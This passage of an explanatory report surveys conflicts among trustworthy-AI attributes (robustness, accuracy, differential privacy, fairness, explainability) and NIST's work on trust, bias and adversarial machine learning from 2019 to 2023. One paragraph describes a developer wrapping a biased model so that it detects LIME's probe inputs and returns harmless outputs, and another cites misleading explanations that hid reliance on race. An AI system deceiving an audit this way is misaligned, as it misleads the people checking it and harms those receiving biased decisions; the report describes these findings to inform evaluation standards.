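| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 95.9% / 2.7% | 91.8% / 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 93.8% / 0.0% | 84.5% / 48.6% |
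| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 93.5% / 7.9% | 88.9% / 82.1% |

The last column gives results for TRADES, a training method that penalises a model for changing its output when the input changes slightly. The SVHN distance leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet also contains a few such images. Robust training did not reduce accuracy on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by nine points, and the model still misclassified about half the attacked images, although the distances suggest that a classifier could be both accurate and robust.

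Yang and colleagues blamed the training methods. The CIFAR-10 model that scored 84.5% on new images scored 98.9% on its training images, so it had learned its training set much better than the task. When they added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, the SVHN model's accuracy rose to 93.5% on ordinary images and 63.2% under attack. Both figures improved, which could not have happened if the first model had already reached a fixed limit.

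This is good evidence that the tradeoff is avoidable for these images, but weaker evidence for other tasks. The distances come from samples, so closer pairs may exist, and building the classifier in the proof requires knowing where every class lies, which no one does in practice. Yang and colleagues warned that curated image sets may give a false sense of security, and that small pixel changes are only a small part of what an attacker could do. Chest X-rays of early pneumonia and healthy lungs may look far more alike than photos of cats and trucks, so someone would have to measure the distances between them before assuming that a classifier could be both accurate and robust.

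*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a different objection, about what counts as an attack. In a two-feature version of the toy problem, an attacker could start with an input whose strong feature is already misleading and reverse the weak one, so that both features point to the other class. One could reasonably say that the input now belongs to that class, and that a classifier which changes its answer has made no mistake. The paper does not count such inputs as proper adversarial examples. Designers of a robustness test would need to settle this point, because an X-ray altered until it really looks like pneumonia shouldn't count against the program that flags it.

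Later work has mostly supported the view that the problem lies in learning. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is finding robust classifiers that also work on new inputs, and stresses how much training data this takes. It also notes that computing a network's exact robust accuracy is generally intractable, which is a practical problem for a standard. For some restricted networks, one can calculate a guaranteed minimum instead. A committee could require that minimum, but networks for which nobody can calculate it would fail however well they resisted attack.

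### What privacy costs small groups

Privacy was missing from the 2019 plan's list of attributes, even though it had the most exact definition of all of them. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Let *M* be a randomised procedure, such as training a model, and let *d* and *d′* be two data sets that differ in one person's record. *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

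Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*d′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The number *δ*, which is normally tiny, allows for rare exceptions. When *δ* is 0, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy. Adding or removing a person can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11 if *ε* is 0.1, and at most 2.72 if *ε* is 1.

When a neural network is trained, each example yields a gradient, a list of numbers for how to adjust the model to do better on that example. The usual way to train under this guarantee is to shorten any gradient longer than a set limit, which researchers call clipping, and then add random noise to the sum of the gradients. With clipping, one person's record can change the model only slightly, and the noise hides most of that change.

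Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that small groups bear most of the cost. Their clearest experiment used handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit, then compared the 8s with the 2s, a digit the model rarely confuses with an 8:

| Training | Accuracy on "2" | Accuracy on "8" |
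|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Private (*ε* = 6.23, *δ* = 0.000001) | 98% | 77% |

Clipping alone lowered the accuracy on 8s to 93%, as did noise alone, but the two together lowered it to 77%. Each batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. At the start of training, the average gradient for 8s had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping to a length of 1 removes more than nine-tenths of a gradient of length 12 but only two-thirds of one of length 3. Clipping therefore removed most of the signal from the 8s, and what remained was about the size of the noise. Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

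That guarantee was already loose, because at *ε* = 6.23 one person's presence could in principle make a result about 500 times as likely. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered values above 10 an unacceptable loss of privacy and reported that smaller values made the models considerably less accurate. A committee that wanted stronger privacy would therefore probably have seen a larger drop in accuracy.

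The researchers found similar effects in less artificial settings. In one, a model learned to classify faces by gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned ones. The test set had the same proportions, so only about 83 of its 5,000 faces were darker-skinned, which is enough to reveal a large gap but not to measure it well. In another, a model judged whether tweets were positive or negative, and private training reduced accuracy more on 1,000 tweets in African-American English than on 60,000 in standard English. To make the task learnable, the researchers had added an emoji indicating the correct answer to 90% of the tweets, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gap would be on real ones.

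Group size doesn't fully explain how much accuracy a group loses under private training. In a set of nature photographs, the private model did well on reptiles although they were relatively rare. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one experiment in which private training lowered accuracy by 7 points for the well-represented classes and 68 points for the rare class. But in two data sets of personal records, Adult and Dutch, the minority did not always lose more. The paper suggests that the outcome also depends on the model, the privacy method and how complicated each group's data are. A standard would therefore have to require accuracy results for each group rather than assume whether private training harms minorities.

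### Can a private program be exactly fair?

The experiments left open whether a better private method could treat groups equally. *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) studied this mathematically, defining fairness as equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. It reported that differential privacy sometimes rules out exact equality, even if the algorithm has complete knowledge of the population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, pointed out that the proof was flawed, because in the population constructed to show unfairness, the two rates that were supposed to differ both equal 1. Agarwal believed the claim was true and proved a stronger version.

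His theorem concerns algorithms that satisfy pure differential privacy and always produce a classifier that is at least approximately fair. Such an algorithm can only produce classifiers that give everyone the same answer. The argument has three steps:

1. With *δ* = 0, if a classifier has any chance of coming out of one data set, it must have some chance of coming out of a neighbouring one, because a positive number can't be less than or equal to e^*ε* times zero. A chain of neighbours connects any two data sets, so the classifier could come out of every data set.
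2. The algorithm's output must always be fair, so this classifier must be fair for every possible population.
3. If a classifier accepts one person and rejects another, someone can invent a population for which it is unfair, with one group made up almost entirely of qualified people whom it rejects and another almost entirely of unqualified people whom it accepts. Only a classifier that never distinguishes between people passes.

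The theorem depends heavily on the word "always", because it counts the chance in step 1 however small it is. Cummings and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that is private, useful and approximately fair with high probability. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, had already designed two algorithms that combine differential privacy with equalized odds, a criterion that also concerns error rates. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) explains that these algorithms are consistent with the impossibility result because they use a *δ* above zero.

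Whether privacy and fairness conflict also depends on the type of decision. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) finds that when people are chosen from a pool of candidates, privacy and perfect fairness are compatible in some cases, but the selection may not be accurate enough to be useful.

A standards committee can accept a small probability of failure, since any test on a finite sample leaves one anyway. The impossibility theorem is therefore not a good reason to leave either attribute out of a standard.

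Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, found a more practical limit by studying how the conflict depends on the number and size of the subgroups in the data. They showed that requiring both strict privacy and high overall accuracy can force a program to be unfair, and that giving up some overall accuracy can restore good fairness. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, still describes privacy, usefulness and fairness as a three-way tradeoff with fundamental limits, and considers the fairness side under-researched.

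### Defences and explanations that leak

Improving one attribute can also damage another that nobody was testing. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested how six defences against adversarial examples affect privacy. Three of the defences come with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. They measured how well membership inference, which tries to determine whether someone's data was used to train a model, worked on the protected models. If a hospital had trained a model on its patients' records, a successful inference could reveal that someone had been a patient there.

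They reported the results as an "advantage" over guessing, which is twice the amount by which the inference's accuracy exceeds 50%. Robust training multiplied the advantage by as much as 4.5 on a set of face images, 2 on pictures of clothing and 3.5 on CIFAR-10. The resulting accuracy depends on the starting point. For example, an inference that is right 55% of the time against an ordinary model has an advantage of 10%. Multiplying that by 4.5 would give an advantage of 45%, which means being right 72.5% of the time.

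The likely cause is the weakness that Yang and colleagues found. Adversarial training makes a model's answers stable around each training example, which gives each example more influence on the model. One robust CIFAR-10 model was right on 99% of its training images and 87% of new ones, compared with 100% and 95% for an ordinary model. A wider gap makes it easier to tell which images the model was trained on. Techniques that narrow the gap might therefore improve accuracy, robustness and privacy together, although Song and colleagues found that the leak also depends on the model's capacity and the size of the attacks it trains against.

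Explanations create another risk, as Google had warned NIST, because they give the user more information about the model than the answer alone. If a program justifies a diagnosis by showing the most similar medical images from its training set, it discloses those patients' images. A less direct explanation, such as a map of the pixels that influenced the answer, might still differ between images the model trained on and images it didn't. Shokri, Strobel and Zick studied this problem in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), which appeared at a conference in 2021.

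The subject now has its own surveys, including *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *SoK* (2026), which covers privacy attacks that use explanations. Some researchers have tried to produce explanations under differential privacy. That would give a committee a number to put into a requirement, but the noise that protects the patients could also make the explanation less faithful to what the model did.

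### Accuracy against models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a model simple enough for a doctor to follow does not generally make more mistakes than a complicated one on tabular data, where each column records something meaningful, such as age or blood pressure. Many people assume that accurate models have to be complicated.

A limit on complexity that keeps models readable can't raise the best achievable accuracy, because readable models are only some of all possible models. But the limit doesn't necessarily lower accuracy either. If three test results contain nearly all the information in the data about a disease, a short checklist may do as well as a neural network with millions of parameters. How much accuracy is lost, if any, depends on the data, so a committee would have to determine it case by case.

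Making a model easier to explain and more resistant to attack sometimes reduces its accuracy. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) tested a method that combines many simple classifiers and counted how many of them an explanation would have to include. Accuracy generally rose with that number. With a different setting, the method used fewer classifiers and resisted attack better, but lost some accuracy. These results come from a single method, so they don't rule out a better one that avoids the loss.

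It does show readability and robustness improving together, and Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar with images. The pixels that most affected a robust model's answer lined up better with what a person would look at. This fits their toy problem, since a robust model can't rely on thousands of faint patterns that people don't notice.

### Which conflicts can research remove?

No future training method can remove a conflict that follows logically from the definitions. With base rates of 50% and 20% and imperfect prediction, a committee has to decide which rates must be equal or how far apart each may be. Research can only make that decision matter less, by producing more accurate programs or better data. Better data could also change the base rates. Risk scores commonly count a new arrest as reoffending, so if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct,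 part of the difference in base rates comes from measuring arrests instead of conduct.

Agarwal's theorem is equally a matter of logic, but a committee can easily avoid its conclusion by allowing a small chance of failure. How much of an obstacle a proof presents therefore depends on how much its assumptions matter to the people who will use the standard.

The losses on CIFAR-10, the 77% accuracy on the digit 8 and the extra leakage from robust models reflect conflicts that depend on current methods or scarce data, so research can reduce them. Dropout already recovered some accuracy and robustness together, and more examples from a small group should help a private model learn that group. A threshold based on the best system of 2019 could soon have been too lenient, so a standard would need to revise its thresholds as methods improve.

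The tradeoff between robustness and accuracy is certain for the toy problem, but for the four image sets it is probably a fault of the methods. When a team fails to build a program with both properties, the failure alone doesn't show whether the task is impossible or the team just hasn't found the right method. Either a proof that such a program exists or an impossibility proof whose assumptions hold for the data would settle the question. Neither kind of proof is possible for explainability until someone defines it precisely enough to calculate with.

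## NIST's research on single attributes, 2020 to 2022

Under the plan's second recommendation, NIST studied explainability, user trust, bias and security one at a time, mostly in separate reports. For explainability, it first had to define the term.

### Four principles of explanation

NIST released a draft on explainability in 2020 and the final version in September 2021. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or to the process behind it. A system that is meant to be explainable should then follow four principles:

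- explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- meaningful: the people it is intended for can understand what it supplies;
- explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output;
- knowledge limits: the system works only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle is the easiest to check but requires very little. Phillips and colleagues include no measure of quality in it, so an X-ray program could arguably satisfy it by printing the same vague sentence after every diagnosis. The second and third principles are meant to prevent that.

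Explanation accuracy differs from decision accuracy because a program can make a correct decision but misstate how it reached it. For example, a program might correctly flag pneumonia because the X-ray came from a portable scanner, which hospitals use for their sickest patients, but give a shadow on the lung as the reason.

Researchers could test whether an explanation is meaningful by asking people to predict what the model would do with a new input, comparing how well people did a task with and without the explanation, or asking people to rate it. The results depend on who takes part, since a radiologist and a patient need different things from an explanation. In one experiment with house prices, people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because seeing more overwhelmed them. A committee that measured explainability by how much a system discloses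 could therefore give a higher score to a system that people understand less well.

One test of explanation accuracy starts with an explanation that marks certain pixels as most important to the model's answer. The tester deletes those pixels step by step and records how far the model's score for that answer falls. If it hardly falls, the pixels probably didn't matter much. But the score could also fall because the model wasn't trained on images with missing pixels, so another version retrains the model on the altered images before measuring again. Phillips and colleagues reported that researchers were still developing metrics for explanation accuracy, while metrics for decision accuracy were well established.

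A developer can also cheat on such tests. LIME, a popular tool, explains a model's decision by running the model on many slightly altered copies of the input and fitting a simple model to the outputs. Researchers showed that a developer can wrap a biased model in a second program that detects these copies and returns harmless outputs for them. LIME then produces a harmless explanation, while real applicants still get biased decisions. Such a system would pass a requirement that named LIME as its test method.

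Phillips and colleagues knew of only limited work on knowledge limits and did not review how to evaluate them, though part of this principle looks fairly easy to test. Their example is a bird classifier that is given a picture of an apple. A laboratory could give it a thousand pictures of fruit and count how often it declined to name a bird. The committee would still have to decide how many needless refusals on pictures of real birds to accept in return.

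Human performance doesn't provide an easy threshold either. Phillips and colleagues compared people against the four principles they had proposed and concluded that people's explanations of their own judgments are largely unreliable. Requiring a program's output to be explained as well as a doctor explains a diagnosis might therefore set a low standard.

In its 2020 call for comments, which the Los Alamos Daily Post reprinted, NIST promised to follow its principles with methods of measurement and eventually a "metrologist's guide to AI systems". The 2021 report calls the principles a roadmap for future measurement. The report gives a committee a definition and a collection of other researchers' metrics, but it doesn't choose among the metrics or propose a test that a system could fail.

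Some doubted that explainability deserved this much attention. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to NIST on Explainable AI* (2020) argued that users' trust probably depends more on a system's accuracy and reliability than on explainability, and that consumers generally care more about price and quality when they buy. This may be true of someone choosing a product, but it is less convincing for a rejected loan applicant, who did not choose the bank's system and may want to dispute its decision.

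### Explaining and interpreting

In April 2021, NIST published a second report on the subject, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021). Broniatowski drew on experimental psychology to argue that "explainability" and "interpretability", terms many people use interchangeably, are separate requirements. An explanation accurately describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to its users' goals and values.

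For the X-ray program, an explanation might list the image features that raised the score and how much each one raised it. An interpretation might be that the score is high enough to justify a second examination, given the harm of missing a case. According to *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, FinRegLab's summary of the report, explanations are more useful to developers and data scientists, while interpretations matter to users and regulators.

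The distinction helps a committee see that a single test can't cover both. An engineer could check the list of features against the model, but only an experiment with doctors could show whether they drew the right conclusion from the score. However, the four principles of September 2021, which Broniatowski co-wrote, don't use this distinction. Their "meaningful" principle is close to interpretability but applies to every kind of explanation, so a committee that consulted both reports would have found two ways of dividing the subject.

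It also took years to get from distinguishing explainability and interpretability to measuring them. In their June 2025 slides, *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues still described the lack of psychometric measures of the two properties as a gap their study was meant to fill.

### An equation for trust

In March 2021, NIST tried to calculate how much a person trusts a system. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), NIST draft 8332, distinguished this from whether the system deserves trust. Stanton and Jensen argued that a system can meet all its technical requirements and still go unused, because people act on what they perceive.

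Their model multiplies three numbers, each between 0 and 1. One stands for the user's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on personality, culture, age, gender and experience. Another stands for how easy and satisfying the system is to use. The third, "perceived technical trustworthiness", combines nine attributes: the seven in the 2019 plan's definition, plus accountability and privacy. The formula is

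perceived technical trustworthiness = Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> × *s*<sub>c</sub>

The sum runs over the nine attributes. The pertinence *p*<sub>c</sub> is how much attribute *c* matters to this user for this task. The user rates each attribute from 1 to 10, and dividing each rating by the total of all nine makes the weights add up to 1. The sufficiency *s*<sub>c</sub> is how good the attribute's measured value seems given what is at stake. It equals the measured value divided by the task's risk, also on a scale from 1 to 10.

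Stanton and Jensen invented two cases. A 56-year-old doctor uses a diagnostic system in a critical care unit, where the risk is 10, and a 26-year-old student uses a music recommender on campus, where the risk is 2.

| Attribute | Doctor's rating | Medical system's value | Student's rating | Music system's value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
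| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |

Both systems are 90% accurate. The doctor's ratings add up to 65, so accuracy has a weight of 9/65, or 0.138 (Stanton and Jensen give 0.1238, an arithmetic error). Its sufficiency is 0.90/10, or 0.09, and its contribution is about 0.012. For the student, the weight is 9/44, or 0.205, the sufficiency is 0.90/2, or 0.45, and the contribution is 0.092. The same accuracy therefore adds more than seven times as much to the student's trust, mainly because a bad song does less harm than a wrong diagnosis.

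Stanton and Jensen worked out the contribution of accuracy only. Adding up the contributions of all nine attributes gives about 0.07 for the medical system and 0.29 for the music system. It is plausible that the student would trust more readily, but the formula oddly limits the doctor's trust, which Stanton and Jensen treat as a probability, to 10%. Dividing by a risk of 10 means that even a medical system scoring 100% on every attribute would reach only 0.10, and the other two numbers in the formula can't exceed 1.

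The sum also lets strong attributes make up for a missing one. The medical system scores zero on accountability, which the doctor rates as highly as any other attribute. Raising that score from 0% to 100% would lift the total only from 0.074 to 0.089. A standard with a separate threshold for each attribute would fail the system on accountability.

Stanton and Jensen called their multiplication illustrative and ended with seven research questions, including how to measure pertinence, what scale sufficiency should use and how to rate risk. They expected the measured values to come from standards and guidelines that other NIST groups were developing. A value such as 75% explainability had no defined meaning yet, and six months later Phillips and colleagues had still not settled on a metric for explainability.

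### Objections to the trust model

The Future of Life Institute's *AI User Trust Comments* (2021) objected that the draft's table of contents listed a table of definitions that was missing from the draft. The institute asked NIST to define the nine attributes, noting that NIST had already defined many of these terms in other publications, though perhaps not in a way that suited AI.

The institute also pointed out that the medical example leaves out the patient. The doctor is the user, but the patient bears most of the risk and may distrust the doctor, regardless of what the doctor thinks of the program. The institute proposed adding "loyalty", meaning the degree to which a system serves a given party's interests. A diagnostic system loyal to the hospital might keep costs down, and one loyal to the doctor might reduce the doctor's liability, both to the patient's detriment. None of the nine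 attributes clearly covers this, since a system can be accurate and secure while serving another party's interests.

In *Standard Evasions*, an essay in Real Life, the researcher Os Keyes objects that the model treats distrust as a fact about the user's perceptions, which a developer could change without improving the system. The model also assumes that people choose what they use, although an employer can impose tracking software on workers. When Keyes and two colleagues interviewed trans people about voice assistants, the participants expected the devices to work but distrusted the companies behind them and what those companies did with the data.

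This criticism is strongest where it concerns people who aren't users. In its announcement, NIST (2021) described the aim as understanding how people experience trust "as they use or are affected by AI systems", but the equation has no term for anyone who is only affected. Keyes is less fair in suggesting that NIST ignored whether systems deserve trust, because Stanton and Jensen wrote that their paper was meant to complement the work on trustworthiness, which other NIST groups were doing.

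There was evidence that people's trust in an AI system can differ from how trustworthy it is. VentureBeat's *NIST's proposal to evaluate trust in AI models faces significant challenges* (2021) described an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations led people to trust a system that relied on prohibited attributes such as race. The explanations closely matched the system's predictions but mentioned only factors correlated with race, such as postcode. In an experiment by IBM researchers, people predicted someone's income with an AI system's help. Showing them the system's confidence score for its prediction increased their trust but did not improve their decisions.

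A standard that required high user trust would therefore reward persuasive systems. It would be more useful to require that people rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A laboratory could test this by giving doctors a mixture of correct and incorrect diagnoses and counting how often they reject the correct ones and accept the incorrect ones, but the draft doesn't propose such a test. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted, Stanton said that the model rested entirely on others' research and on principles of cognition, and he asked for ideas on how to validate it experimentally.

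NIST took comments until 30 July 2021 and promised a final version, but withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 without publishing one. NIST gave no reason in its withdrawal notice. It now keeps the project's page "for historical purposes" and presents the project as groundwork for newer research on measuring user trust. That research informs a wider programme, whose page was renamed *Human-Centered SI* after a September 2026 executive order replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

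### Bias beyond the data

The 2019 plan barely mentioned bias, but in January 2021 Congress passed a law directing NIST to support standards and guidelines for testing training data and applications for bias. In June 2021, NIST published a draft of Special Publication 1270, which proposed managing bias before a system is designed, while developers build it and once it is in use.

The draft lists more than 35 types of bias. In *Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Starts With Institutional Reform*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Grant and Xu (2021) argued that many of these are not technical, so better algorithms alone can't remove them. They criticised NIST for proposing to consult experts and end users but not, for example, people in jail awaiting trial. The *Comment of 20 Organizations in Response to NIST SP 1270* (2021) also said that technical fixes are important but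 not enough.

Grant and Xu also asked NIST to set clear standards for when an organisation should abandon an AI system or not build it at all. Without such standards, a developer could follow every stage of the draft's process, find serious bias at each, and still deploy the system.

NIST published the final version in March 2022. It describes three categories of bias. Systemic bias comes from the rules and practices of institutions that favour some groups, whether or not anyone intends it. Computational and statistical bias comes from data or algorithms, as when a sample doesn't represent the population. Human-cognitive bias comes from systematic errors in how people think, including those who build a system and those who read its output.

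With the X-ray program, a group with less access to hospitals might appear in the records only when its members are very ill, which is a systemic bias. If the developer then trains the program on too few films from that group, the resulting errors reflect a statistical bias. A tired radiologist who accepts whatever the program suggests adds a human-cognitive bias. A laboratory that measures error rates for each group might find the combined effect, but it couldn't tell from those rates alone which of the three biases caused it. To find the human-cognitive bias, it would have to test the radiologist and the program together.

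The categories are useful for deciding where to look for bias, but they do not measure how much bias a system has, and NIST sets no limit on it. NIST acknowledged this in the publication's title, which begins "Towards a Standard".

### A common language for attacks

NIST's work on security started earliest. In October 2019, two months after the plan, it released draft report 8269, a taxonomy and terminology of adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend systems that learn from data. NIST published the final version more than four years later, in January 2024, under a new number, NIST AI 100-2, and issued a revised edition in March 2025.

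The taxonomy classifies an attack by the stage of learning when it happens and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion attacks use adversarial examples to make a trained model fail. Poisoning attacks tamper with the model's training data. Privacy attacks, such as membership inference, extract information about the model or its training data. The later editions treat generative models separately, because an attacker may also want to misuse a model that is working normally.

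A usable requirement needs these distinctions, because "resistant to attack" means little unless a standard specifies what the attacker knows and may change. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested only small changes to pixels, so a buyer cannot use their results to judge whether a system would withstand poisoned training data or a sticker placed on the photographed object. A committee could use the taxonomy to state which of these it meant, but it would still have to choose the attacks, the test data and the share of attacks that a system must withstand.

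The 2025 edition also addresses tradeoffs, which the 2019 plan had left out. It warns that nobody can maximise all the attributes of a trustworthy system at once. A system tuned only for accuracy tends to be less robust and less fair, while one tuned for robustness may lose accuracy and fairness. Organisations may therefore have to set priorities according to the system and its use. The edition describes the full extent of these tradeoffs as an open research problem.

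This advice is sound for choosing among today's systems, but it would be too strong as a general rule, because the conflict between robustness and accuracy may come from training methods, as Yang and colleagues argued. It also leaves the choice to each organisation, so two hospitals could follow it and reach opposite decisions about privacy and accuracy.

### NIST's own account

In March 2022, NIST reported to the House committee that had asked what the agency had done with the plan. *A Report to Congress* counts the following as steps under the second recommendation: new research on explainability, bias, security, user trust and evaluation; a series of workshops; and four publications. Only Broniatowski's publication was final at the time. The other three were the drafts on user trust, adversarial machine learning and bias.

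It found the other agencies' direct participation in AI standards activities "to be minimal", although nearly all of them had told NIST in a questionnaire that AI was relevant to their work. Some said they would have valued a larger role but lacked the resources, and several added that their needs were too diverse to coordinate easily. NIST had set up a working group on coordination in April 2021 and expected it to address many of these gaps.

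The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for much of the outside research. NIST lists a programme on fairness in AI that NSF ran with Amazon, grants with the Partnership on AI to study AI's effects on society, and broader programmes that invited proposals on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. NIST gives no amounts. In 2020, NSF also began funding a network of AI research institutes, including one on trustworthy AI for climate science, and in 2021 it called for another that would involve NIST and focus on trustworthy AI.

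That institute opened in May 2023 as the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, led by the University of Maryland. NSF and NIST gave it 20 million dollars for five years. The call for it came two years after the 2019 plan and the money almost two years after that, so its research could not have informed any standard written before 2023.

### More definitions than measurements

NIST did best on the plan's fourth task, identifying further research needs. Stanton and Jensen listed seven open questions, Phillips and colleagues identified which kinds of evaluation were missing, and almost every workshop had a similar purpose. The broad first task, to support research and evaluation, also had visible results. The third task, research for risk management standards, largely became part of preparing the AI RMF.

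NIST reported much less progress on the second task, to develop metrics and data sets. Its account of its work under the recommendation names no new metric or data set, though it mentions that the law lets agencies spend money on data sets and on facilities for testing AI. In June 2021, almost two years after the plan, NIST was still holding a workshop to identify the most pressing needs in AI measurement.

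NIST began with definitions partly because Congress, in the 2021 law, told it to establish common ones for more than ten properties, including explainability, robustness and fairness. Researchers also have to define an attribute before they can measure it. But a definition written without trying to measure anything can turn out to be unusable, and the trust model already contains nine percentages that no test produces.

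NIST knew how to measure AI systems, having tested face recognition since 2000. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they never see. In the simplest task, the program determines whether two photographs show the same person. It can wrongly match two different people, a false positive, or fail to match two photographs of one person, a false negative. NIST typically fixes the rate of one error and reports the other, so that a developer can't improve its result just by changing how similar two photographs must be to count as a match.

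In December 2019, NIST published results for 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one matching, false positives were often between 10 and 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Several algorithms from Asian developers didn't have the same large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that more varied training data might help.

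NIST could measure such rare errors because face matching yields many comparisons. A thousand people with one photograph each give 499,500 pairs, though the pairs are not all independent. A program that makes one false match per 100,000 comparisons would make about ten in a million comparisons, while a program with a false match rate a hundred times higher would make about a thousand. Random variation can't explain a difference that large. NIST could publish the error rates for each group and let readers judge the gap, so it did not need everyone to agree on a definition of fairness.

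For one kind of program, face recognition, NIST had measured both accuracy and an important form of bias, using a defined metric, a repeatable test and enough data to keep the uncertainty small. This work began long before the plan, and NIST did not list it among its steps under the second recommendation. The same approach would be hard to use for explainability. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, and government agencies had millions of labelled photographs to lend, but there is no comparable collection of correct explanations.

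NIST did not set a pass mark for face recognition either. A false match rate that is acceptable for sorting holiday photographs could be dangerously high for identifying a suspect, and NIST left the buyers and agencies that use the results to decide what rate to accept.

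## From the 2019 list to seven characteristics, 2021 to 2023

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which required NIST in January 2021 to work on bias, also gave it two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. This became the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The provision, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires the framework to "establish common definitions and characterizations" for twelve aspects of trustworthiness: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. The framework must also cover "other properties" that are common across all sectors.

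Only three of the twelve (explainability, safety and security) were among the seven attributes in the 2019 plan's definition. Congress left out accuracy and reliability, although the phrase "other properties" allowed NIST to add them. The list also mixes qualities that people want in a system, such as safety, with bias, which is usually a fault, and with validation and verification, which are checks that someone carries out. NIST therefore couldn't define or test all twelve in the same way.

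Unlike the 2019 plan, the law specifies funding amounts. Congress authorised $64 million for NIST's work on AI standards in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must later appropriate the money. Under the U.S. Code, the framework should also align with international standards where appropriate and must not require anyone to use specific products.

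### Sorting attributes by how to measure them

In 2021, NIST asked the public for information to help it write the framework, and proposed eight characteristics of trustworthy AI. In October it followed with NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a draft paper that sorted these and some broader values into three classes:

- technical attributes: accuracy, reliability, robustness, and resilience or security;
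- socio-technical attributes: explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias;
- guiding principles: fairness, accountability and transparency.

The classes differed mainly in how far a machine could do the measuring. NIST argued that an automated process could measure the technical attributes with little human input. Engineers could therefore develop measures that work in any field and write them into requirements with specific thresholds. The socio-technical attributes depend on people's judgments of a system, and the guiding principles depend on what a society values. If this sorting had worked, it would have shown standards committees which attributes they could turn into pass-or-fail requirements first.

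The first draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 17 March 2022, kept the three classes and their members. The Bipartisan Policy Center called the approach comprehensive in its *Response to NIST on Draft Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework*.

The classes were hard to separate, though. The October paper first gives privacy as an example of a guiding principle and transparency as a matter of perception, but later puts privacy among the socio-technical attributes and transparency among the principles. The March draft puts bias and fairness in different classes, but calls the absence of harmful bias a necessary condition for fairness.

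The classes also did not match what researchers could measure. Privacy was in the class said to need significant human input, although differential privacy had a more exact definition than anything in the technical class. Bias was in the same class as privacy, but NIST had already measured one form of it by running face recognition programs on millions of photographs. Deciding how much accuracy is enough requires human judgment, even though accuracy was in the technical class, and NIST called that threshold "highly context-dependent" in the March draft.

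Some of the definitions also changed. In October 2021, a reliable model was one whose output changed little when its input changed slightly. By March 2022, reliability meant giving consistent results, and sensitivity to small changes in the input had become a measure of robustness. A laboratory that ran the same sensitivity test in both months would have reported the result as reliability in October and as robustness in March. Under the March definition, a program that made the same wrong diagnosis every time could count as reliable.

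### Why NIST dropped the three classes

NIST's second draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) of 18 August, replaced the classes with a single list of seven characteristics. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), called this one of the most significant changes and noted that NIST placed none of the seven above the others.

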